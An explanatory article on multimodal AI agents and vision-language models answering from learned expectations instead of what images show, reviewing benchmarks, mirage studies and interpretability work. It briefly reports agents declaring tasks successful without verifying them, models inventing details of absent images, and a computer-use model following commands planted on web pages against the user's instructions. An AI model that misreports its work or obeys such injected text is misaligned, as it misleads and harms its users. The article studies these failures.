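# When multimodal AI agents act on prior expectations instead of what they perceive

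## What an agent observes and what it already expects

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A multimodal agent is a vision-language model that acts in steps, such as clicking, typing, calling a software tool or steering a vehicle, and receives new input after each one. An observation is anything it receives about the current situation, such as a photograph, a screenshot or a tool's output. The model also has priors, which are expectations it learned in training. Observations and priors usually agree. Prior override occurs when a clear observation contradicts a prior and the model's output follows the prior anyway. In an agent, this can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer.

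A computer-use agent is a multimodal agent that operates a computer, browser or phone through its interface. A user might ask one to turn on automatic backup and then delete some local files. If backup is off, the agent should click the switch. If backup is already on, the agent should go straight to deleting the files, because clicking the switch would turn backup off. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the agent has to look at the screen to know which action is right.

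Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, tested this situation with phone screenshots of switches and checkboxes. They paired each screenshot with two instructions, one that calls for a click and one that the current state already satisfies. When the instruction was already satisfied and the agent should have stopped, the small open agent OS-Atlas-7B clicked 64% of the time, UI-TARS-7B 48%, and the much larger Qwen-2-VL-72B 21%. Not all of these clicks hit the switch, but OS-Atlas-7B would have flipped a correct setting in 29% of the cases. The opposite error, stopping when a click was needed, stayed below 4% for all three models. In a hand check of 200 on/off labels, 91% were right, but label errors should affect both kinds of instruction about equally and cannot explain the large gap between the two error rates. Newer models have replaced all three since these tests were run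 in 2025.

### What reaches the model at each step

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes the loop as it works in late 2026. The developer's application sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The application carries these out and returns a result for each. The model either requests more actions or ends with a text reply. It has no direct connection to the computer and observes only what the application sends back.

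*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) writes the same arrangement as a policy, $\pi(A_t \mid S_t, H_t, I)$. The model picks action $A_t$ given the screen state $S_t$, the history of earlier actions $H_t$ and the instruction $I$. It can receive the screen as pixels or as page structure, a text description that software supplies alongside or instead of the pixels. OpenAI documents both routes for its own models. In its page-reading example, the model gets the page's text and a list of elements, each with a role and a label, such as a button labelled "Create badge". The developer's code fills this list. If the code supplies a switch's label but not whether the switch is on or off, the model must look elsewhere or guess.

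Tool results can also contain very little information. Anthropic requires an image in return only when the model requests a screenshot or a zoomed view. After a click, the application can simply return the text "OK". The model may also request several actions in a single reply, so an agent could click the backup switch, open the file manager and start deleting files before receiving a new screenshot. Claude typically ends such a batch with a screenshot, and the application can attach one if it does not. Anthropic's guide still warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests a prompt that asks for a screenshot after every step. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports similar behaviour in several runs of screen-operating agents, which finished a plausible sequence of steps and declared success without confirming that the file or setting had been saved.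 This is not strictly prior override, because no observation contradicted the agents' expectations. The agents relied on those expectations instead of checking the screen again.

An agent's record of the screen also has gaps in time. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that agents usually rely on a single screenshot after each action, so the model never sees a message that appears and vanishes in between. Older screenshots may also be removed from the history. For all but its newest models, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing the rest every 25 turns. After that, the model's only record of a setting it checked forty steps ago is any text it wrote about it.

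### Where priors come from and why they usually help

In most vision-language models, according to *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025), a vision component turns the image into features, and an adapter converts those features into a form that the language model can process alongside the words. The language model has typically already been trained on a great deal of text, which contains a lot of information about how the world looks.

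In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how the text a language model learns from affects its later performance on visual tasks. They trained 16 versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on a single kind of text, then attached a vision component and trained it on images. Training on reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics, academic writing) or on text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food, produced the best results on tasks such as spatial understanding and object counting. Han and colleagues call the knowledge gained from text a "visual prior", and say they do not mean a Bayesian probability distribution.

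In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "prior" more narrowly, to mean a statistical regularity learned in training that biases later predictions. It may be a fact about the world, such as the number of legs on a bird, or a visual pattern, such as an object's usual pose. They distinguish the prior answer, which the regularity favours, from the grounded answer, which the image supports. For an ordinary peacock both are "two", and they differ only when someone edits the picture to add a leg. Ordinary photographs therefore cannot show whether a model counted the legs or recognised the bird and recalled the number.

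An agent needs priors because screens are cluttered and partly hidden. Even interpreting a grey knob at the left end of a small oval as a switch in the "off" position takes prior knowledge. The important question is how much weight the agent should give its priors once it has something to observe.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule gives a yardstick. In its odds form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicts that evidence than the other:

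$$\frac{P(\text{five legs}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{four legs}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{five legs})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{four legs})}\times\frac{P(\text{five legs})}{P(\text{four legs})}$$

Suppose a system is asked how many legs the dog in a picture has, and the prior odds of five rather than four are 1 to 10,000 (the numbers in this example are invented). A blurry image that seems to show a fifth leg might be 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. Multiplying gives odds of 1 to 10, so "four" is still the better answer, with a probability of about 91%. If the image is sharp and clearly shows all five legs, it might be a million times more likely if the dog has five. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of "five", and a system that still answers "four" is giving the image too little weight. The two answers are equally probable when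 the image is 10,000 times more likely with five legs than with four.

If an agent says that a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs, whether it has made an error of reasoning depends on how clear the picture is. This is why the definition of prior override requires a clear observation.

The backup switch is an easier case because the prior is much weaker. Suppose a setting is off nine times in ten when a user asks to turn it on. The prior odds that backup is already on are then 1 to 9. If a legible switch in the "on" position is 1,000 times more likely when backup is on than when it is off, seeing one raises the odds to about 111 to 1. The prior is strong enough to justify guessing that backup is off when the screen is missing, but far too weak to justify clicking a switch that the agent can see is on.

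This standard has limits. A neural network may not store its expectations as separate probabilities, and nobody can calculate an exact likelihood ratio from a photograph. The right prior odds also depend on where the picture came from, since five-legged dogs are common in image sets that researchers have edited to include them. Experimenters can still make sure the evidence is clear to people. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had two annotators label each main test image without knowing the intended answer, and kept the image only if both chose that answer.

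### Where the action comes loose from the observation

When an agent clicks a switch that was already on, the break between screen and action can lie in three different places.

The relevant detail may never have been encoded in the model's internal representation of the image. For example, Anthropic has developers shrink large screenshots, and its sample code limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels, so a small pale switch on a high-resolution display may become illegible. A better view fixes this, and the zoom tool exists partly to provide one.

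The model may instead encode the evidence but fail in arbitration, the internal process that selects an answer when observation and prior expectation conflict. In this case, the model represents the switch as on but reports that it is off, as it expected. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that many errors of vision-language models are of this kind, because the visual information can be recovered from inside the models it examined even when their final answer is wrong. A higher-resolution image would do little to correct such an error.

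The model may instead reach the correct reading, even write "backup is already on", and still click. Action authority is missing here. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving models, defines it by how much the action changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

An observer sees the same wrong click in all three cases, and poor aim alone can also produce it. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose to click when a click was needed, but hit the right spot only about 20% of the time. A low score on a test like theirs is therefore not enough to show that an agent acted on a prior.

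Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes for still images with a sequence of checks in *VLind-Bench*. One of their generated pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Before a model's answer about the sword counts, the model must show that it knows the real statue holds a torch, that it can recognise the statue in the picture, and that it accepts the sword when a written description mentions it. The last check catches models that avoid contradicting common sense in text as well as images. The model must then judge from the picture alone what the statue is holding. All the models tested except GPT-4o still relied heavily on the language prior.

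The preliminary checks can miss a perception failure, though. In the statue example, the recognition check covers the statue but not the sword, so a model that failed to encode the sword could pass every check and still have its error classified as "language prior". Ruling this out requires experiments on the model's internal representations.

### Outdated and misleading screens

An agent can also act on what it observed and still do the wrong thing because the screen has since changed. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Another program could switch backup on in that time. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed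 but is no longer valid when the agent performs it.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide timing failures more finely:

- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: newer evidence arrives before the decision is final, but the agent acts on the older observation.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong by the time the application receives it.
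- Late: the chance to act has already passed.

Their "stale" is narrower than that of Su and colleagues, since it requires that newer evidence was there to use.

One task is to click a moving balloon. In the illustrated example, the agent picks the correct spot for the image it received, but the click misses by 84 pixels because the balloon has drifted. With a Qwen3.8-27B agent and a fast balloon, aiming at the balloon's latest observed position instead of its original one raised success from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. The failures came from an outdated image, not from an expectation learned in training.

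Obeying a misleading screen is close to the reverse of prior override, because the observation has too much influence on the action. A web page might contain a command to turn backup off, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows such commands even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Making the model defer to anything on the screen might fix prior override but make this problem worse.

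### The problem before agents

The tendency to answer from expectation predates multimodal agents. Researchers documented it around 2016 in visual question answering, where a system answers a written question about a picture. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested three systems on partial questions. After half the words, the simplest system had already reached its final answer for 40% of the questions. The paper also examined 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, the simplest system gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The two newer systems did so for 42% and 40%.

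The systems were more accurate than their overall average on questions where they repeated one answer for just over half the images. The winner of that year's competition scored 73% on these questions and 60% overall. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that repeating answers was in a sense correct, given the systems' training data.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that a few answers dominated some types of question in the VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the picture scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

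Goyal and colleagues asked crowd workers to find, for each question, a second, similar image with a different answer. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have helped, because the wording of each question would still have given its answer away. The best system they tested, trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% accuracy to 54.2% on the new pairs, and a system that received no image fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. Training the best system on a balanced set of about the original size raised its accuracy to 56.1%, and training it on the full balanced set, roughly twice as large, raised it to 59.1%.

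For 22% of the questions, the workers could not find a suitable second image among the 24 candidates. Sometimes the object was too small for the similar photographs to include it. In other cases the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. Answers that hardly vary create the strongest priors, and testing those priors generally requires an edited or generated image.

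## Answers when the image is missing or breaks the usual pattern

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's answer depends on an image. In an ablation, they remove, blank or replace one input, here the image, and measure how much the answers change. They can also give the model a counterfactual image, which has been edited to break a familiar pattern, such as a photograph of a dog with a fifth leg added. They then check whether the answer follows the image or the model's prior.

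Removing the image is an easy test to run because it works on any existing set of questions. If accuracy drops to the level of random guessing, the model needed the images. High accuracy without images is harder to interpret, because when several cues support the same answer, removing one may change nothing, even if the model was using it (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, *Ill-Posed by Design*, 2026).

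A counterfactual image, such as a picture of a five-legged dog, can help show whether a model is answering from memory or from what it sees, but a model that says "four legs" may have missed the fifth leg or miscounted. Experimenters therefore check that the model can answer the same question about the ordinary picture, and that people can answer it about the edited one. They also record which wrong answer the model gives, because miscounts should vary while recalled answers should match the usual number. Even a well-made counterfactual test provides little evidence of how often a model goes wrong in everyday use, where such images are rare.

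### Descriptions of images that do not exist

*Mirage*, a Stanford study published in March (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), asked models about images that nobody had attached. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and satellite views. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, when they should have said that there was no image. The researchers call such a description a "mirage" and the share of questions that produce one the "mirage rate".

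The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate and said a non-existent crowd had exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomy. GPT-5 also judged the responses. A response counted as a mirage unless GPT-5 flagged it as uncertain or as mentioning a missing image, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

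How often mirages occur also depends on the prompt. A common evaluation instruction tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and adding it raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat applications than through their developer interfaces. Adding a line stating that the message had one attachment largely removed that difference.

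In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The prompt said an image was attached, but none was. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases were more common in total, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues raise the same concern about automated workflows, in which one program may drop an image before the next one receives it. In these cases the model answers from its expectations when it should report that the image is missing. This differs from prior override, in which the model's expectations prevail over an image that contradicts them.

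### Benchmark accuracy without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, leaving the prompts unchanged and removing the images or video frames. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. Three of the benchmarks cover medicine and biology: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and general video. The mirage score is the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps:

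$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

These numbers sound worse than they are because the mirage score does not correct for guessing. The VQA-RAD questions used here have yes/no answers, so coin flips would get about half of them right. If a model scored 75% with the images, coin flips without them would give it a mirage score of about 67% (50/75).

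Scores also vary widely around the averages. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and scored 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of about 47%. The images added 37 points, more than the model scored without them, although the paper states that images added less than the no-image score for every model and benchmark.

To test how well a model could answer chest X-ray questions from the text alone, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations full of visual findings, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones in the dataset.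 Qwen2.5-3B is about nine months older than ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions before this training. It had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answer options.

With the image missing, GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when a sentence added to the ordinary prompt disclosed this and asked for a best guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better with the ordinary prompt in 23, better with the guessing prompt in five, and equally well in two.

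Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes. When told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it answers as if the image were there, it also draws on hidden regularities in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this is an inference from behaviour, and a reworded prompt can change accuracy for other reasons. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need their image by asking a model to guess without it, and this check will miss some of those questions.

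### Is the benchmark at fault, or the model?

A high score without images may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than in the model. Question writers leave clues in the text, and a model can use them to pick the likeliest option, as a good exam candidate would. It might still use every image properly when it gets one. The chest X-ray result fits this explanation well, since a model with no vision component cannot show that vision-language models ignore the images they receive. A smaller finding from the same study also fits. Adding MicroVQA's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, probably because the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, or some of its questions, in training.

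One way to test the objection is to remove every question that models can answer without the image, then test them on the rest with the image. Asadi and colleagues call their version B-Clean. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without images and removed any question that at least one of the three got right. About a quarter of the questions remained. Much of that loss is due to chance, because if three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 58% of the time.

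The table gives each model's accuracy with images, first on the full benchmark and then on the surviving questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

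On MMMU-Pro, the models correctly answered at least two thirds of the questions that all three had answered incorrectly without images. They must have been using the images, so the objection largely holds for that benchmark. On MicroVQA, they scored about as well as random guessing among five options. Either they could not interpret the microscope images or their expectations outweighed what they saw, and it is impossible to tell which from accuracy alone.

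In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's individual choices with and without the picture. VMMU contains 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. The researchers kept only questions with a chart, diagram or other picture that matters. Five commercial models averaged 51.47% accuracy without the pictures, compared with 25.92% for guessing. Supplying the pictures raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

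On average, 41.95% of the errors that remained when the picture was present repeated the answer the same model had given without it. The share ranged from 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47% for Gemini 3 Pro. Dang and colleagues interpret these repeated answers as cases where the picture failed to override the model's prior.

Some of the overlap must be coincidence. The no-image prompt forced the model to choose an option, and if it chose at random among three wrong options, it would match a given wrong answer a third of the time. A model that misunderstands the physics in a question will also make the same mistake with or without the diagram. The 41.95% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of errors in which the model followed a prior instead of the picture, and coincidence alone could produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's share. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share partly because it made so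 few errors. Its repeated errors came to 5.5% of all questions, the lowest of the five models.

Dang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the exams. Without the pictures, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 253 questions as familiar. The researchers could match only 56 to the original exam source, and removing those 56 changed the five models' average accuracy by 0.06 points. They also sorted two models' no-image answers by type, and most came from subject knowledge and from ruling out implausible options. These are ordinary ways to answer test questions, which supports the view that no-image accuracy reflects the questions more than how a model treats pictures.

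The objection applies much less to the mirage rate, because Phantom-0's questions have no options to rule out and no right answer to guess. A model that gives a plate number from an image that doesn't exist has made an error, however well the question was written.

### Clues in the text or imagined pictures

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suspect that writing better questions, without clues in the wording, would solve only part of the problem. They distinguish textual bias, in which a model answers from the wording alone, from "spurious images", in which it forms an internal representation of visual content it was never given and answers from that.

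The researchers studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They classed a model's answer to a question with an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and as normal if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They then had another model paraphrase each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings about the same image where one produced a mirage-like answer and the other a normal one.

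They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal activity, on these pairs. For radiology questions, a linear probe separated the two kinds of answer with 75% accuracy in Ovis and 72% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the answers reached 62% and 59%. The models therefore seem to contain some internal trace of the difference even when they have the image.

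The evidence for two separate mechanisms is more indirect. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how far a question $Q$ raises the model's probability of the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an uninformative prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI}(Q)=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset)$$

They call this the Prior Harnessing Index. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The negative score means the question text made the right answer less likely. VQA-RAD still produced many mirage-like answers, and GPT-5-mini rated 98% of the questions behind them as unanswerable without the picture. Because the wording helped so little, the researchers suspect that the models were relying on imagined visual content.

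They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by altering the models' internal activity. Some of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Many VQA-RAD questions have yes/no answers, and a model that defaults to "no" will give the same answers with or without the image, even if it isn't inventing any image content.

### Sizes recalled from memory

Size estimation helps show what information a model gets from a picture. A single photograph doesn't show an object's real size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. The model has to combine what is in the photograph with prior knowledge of how big microwaves or chairs usually are. Meivar and colleagues wrote 331 questions about objects in 70 everyday scenes, measured each object with a tape measure, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true length.

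ChatGPT 5.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly from the text alone. The best of 12 open models got 30.8% with the photographs, and one person who estimated the sizes from the photographs got 39.3%. But on a second set of 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, such as shoes and laptops, the two best open models got 43.6% and 38.9%, while text-only ChatGPT got 32.4%.

ChatGPT never received the photographs, so the comparison shows how well a model can do from general knowledge on a task that sounds purely visual, but not whether ChatGPT would have used the photographs. Testing the same model with and without them is more informative. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the two best open models on the everyday scenes, scored 24.8% without the photographs and 30.8% with them.

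Qwen3.5-397B's score depended heavily on how the experimenter removed the image. On the larger set, it scored 30.3% with no image and 1.2% with a blank grey one. On the everyday scenes, it scored 4.8% with the grey image. A grey image is still an input, and an ablation that uses one can make a model look far more dependent on its images than an ablation that leaves them out.

Meivar and colleagues also kept the questions the same but greyed out everything in the photographs except one object, either the one in the question or a different one from the same scene. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33.0% with the right object visible and 11.1% with the wrong one, and eight of the 12 models showed a clear drop. Warping the perspective of the whole scene, which should disturb any estimate based on geometry, consistently lowered only one model's accuracy. Most of these models seem to use the photograph to identify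 the object and then recall how big such objects usually are.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

Recognising an object and recalling its usual properties works well until the object is unusual. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with 1,392 images in seven domains. They used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", because earlier tests often put the expected answer in the question, which could itself mislead a model. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

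The researchers first asked the models about 66 unaltered images from six of the domains, and every model answered every question correctly. On the main test images, average accuracy was 17.05%.

| Domain | Change to the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered elements, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
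| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half the images altered so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The illusion score inflates the average because half of the illusion images are unaltered and guessing is right about 50% of the time. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

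The wrong answers were mostly the ones common knowledge would suggest. The researchers wrote down this expected answer for each altered image before the test, and across all seven domains, 75.7% of the models' answers, right or wrong, matched it. For the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models couldn't rely on the grids being well known, but 56% of the wrong counts there still followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Expectations can evidently come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

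Some of the errors are probably ordinary failures of perception or counting. Models scored 0.4% on car logos, which are small in the images, and 17.6% on shoe logos, which are larger. The lines on a Go board are hard for anyone to count at a glance, and people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The errors on animal legs are stronger evidence that models rely on prior expectations, because a probe could recover the leg count from the models' vision components with 95% accuracy.

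Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of expected answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the familiar setting pushes models towards the familiar answer. However, the procedure also cropped or simplified many of the images, which would make counting easier even for a model with no expectations.

Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, improved accuracy only slightly. Printing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points. Showing examples of altered animals did not help here, although Wang and colleagues later found that demonstrations can correct such errors. When the researchers gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by less than two points. GPT-5 and Grok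 4, which came out later in 2025, showed much the same behaviour. Molmo-7B-D and Moondream-2B, small models with specific training in counting, averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five better-known models.

### Small counts and a human baseline

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to reduce the role of counting difficulty. It has 554 pairs of realistic generated pictures. In each pair, one picture is ordinary and the other changes the number of some familiar part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. Most of the counts are small, and the researchers checked every picture by hand.

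Twenty-five people answered each question after seeing the picture for a few seconds. Their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. A majority of 25 will be more accurate than most individuals, so these figures overstate how well a typical person would do, but they show that the edits are easy to see.

Accuracy across 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, with four answer options and reasoning switched off. Models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual count made up about 77% of the errors, compared with the roughly one third expected if models had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

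Counting accuracy on ordinary pictures can be a poor guide to accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did best on the edited pictures, with 64.6%.

Models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when an edit removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22–36% of the time when an edit added something. Difficulty in counting also played some part, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

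Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the expectation:

- Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The picture itself was enough to trigger the usual answer.
- Blurring everything except the parts to count raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what was there also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.
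- Switching on reasoning in four open models raised their average by 3.8 points.

Blurring, which hides the context but leaves the counted parts unchanged, helped far less than removing backgrounds, which gave Vo and colleagues a 21-point gain. The two studies used different models and pictures, and a feather or a hoof can still reveal the animal, but a good part of the larger gain may have come from simpler images rather than from the loss of a misleading background.

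The rise in accuracy from 2% on animal legs in 2025 to 49.5% in *CounterCount* doesn't measure progress either, because the two tests used different pictures, counts and models. They also used different answer formats, but that explains little of the gap. Vo and colleagues asked models for a number, while the 49.5% comes from a choice of four answers that always included the right one. When Alzahrani and colleagues asked for a number instead, average accuracy was still 46.8%. Separating the effects of the other differences would require running the same models on both tests.

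The newest models in these counterfactual tests are Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. Alzahrani and colleagues tested both only with reasoning off, and their results do not cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

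## Failing to see versus seeing and answering from expectation

A model that answers "yellow" for a blue banana may never have extracted the colour from the picture (the perceptual explanation), or it may have extracted the colour but still answered from its expectation that bananas are yellow (the arbitration explanation).

Perceptual failure can also explain errors that match prior expectations. A vision component compresses a picture into a limited set of features and loses some details. A model that recognises a banana but can't tell its colour should answer "yellow", because that is the best guess. Its mistakes would cluster on the usual answer, just as they would if it had perceived the colour but answered from expectation. So when most wrong leg counts match the animal's usual number, either explanation could account for them.

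The case for arbitration, in which a model sees the picture correctly but answers from expectation, rests largely on tests that don't change the picture. If new wording or a few examples in the prompt lead the same model to the right answer, it must have received the necessary information from the picture. Researchers can also search the network's internal activity for the colour the model failed to report. Finding it there doesn't prove that the model could have used it, because later parts of the network may be unable to use it in that form.

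### Reading answers out of the middle of a network

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) examined ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and 727 in which the usual size order of two objects was reversed. The colour results are more reliable than the size results. When the question was changed from which object was bigger to which was smaller, agreement fell to 48–54%, so the models may have been reacting partly to a keyword in the question.

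These models process their input through a stack of 28 to 80 layers. At each layer, every token (a fragment of text or a patch of the image) has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. To produce an answer, the model converts the last token's hidden state at the final layer into a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A method called the logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers, to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there:

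$$\text{logit}^{(\ell)}(t)=\text{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\cdot W[t]$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, LN is the model's final rescaling step, and $W[t]$ holds the output weights for vocabulary entry $t$. At every layer, the researchers compared the highest logit among six written forms of "blue" with the highest among six forms of "yellow". They looked for the crossover, the layer where the logit for the colour in the picture first overtakes the logit for the usual colour and stays higher at the next layer.

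On average, the crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. An early crossover did not make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% and the smaller InternVL2 at 66%, yet the picture's colour was ahead at the final layer for 96% of pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2. That share rose with size in the weaker models, reaching 87% in the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 and going from 75% to 96% between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL.

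The models also differed in how strongly they favoured the colour in the picture. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. In LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 this difference was 3.2 to 5.7, or odds of roughly 25 to 1 up to 300 to 1 in favour of the picture's colour. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next it was 0.6 to 1.0, or odds of less than 3 to 1, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

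The logit lens applies the final layer's conversion from activations to words to earlier layers. It can miss a colour that an earlier layer represents in a form this conversion does not turn into a word. A low score for "blue" halfway through the network is therefore weak evidence that the colour is absent there.

### Colour information behind right and wrong answers

To test whether the models had registered the colour, the researchers ran each one on a blue banana and an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between the hidden states shortly before the crossover. If wrong answers came from a failure to see, the distance should be smaller when the model answered "yellow", but it generally was not. The average distance for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones. In six of the ten models the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and in three of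 the other four the distance was larger for the wrong answers.

This distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, not just colour, so the researchers also trained linear probes to identify the colour itself. The probes' AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation) was above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every model and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was nearly the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". This is the study's best evidence for arbitration, because it compares right and wrong answers within a single model. However, the rest of the network may not be able to use the colour information that the probes detect.

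The study also reports two less informative correlations across its seven smaller models. A model's success rate correlated at 0.847 with its average logit gap at the final layer, but at only 0.198 with the strength of its colour encoding. However, the study counts an answer as a success when the picture's colour has the higher logit at that layer, so a model with a large gap in that direction will almost inevitably have a high success rate.

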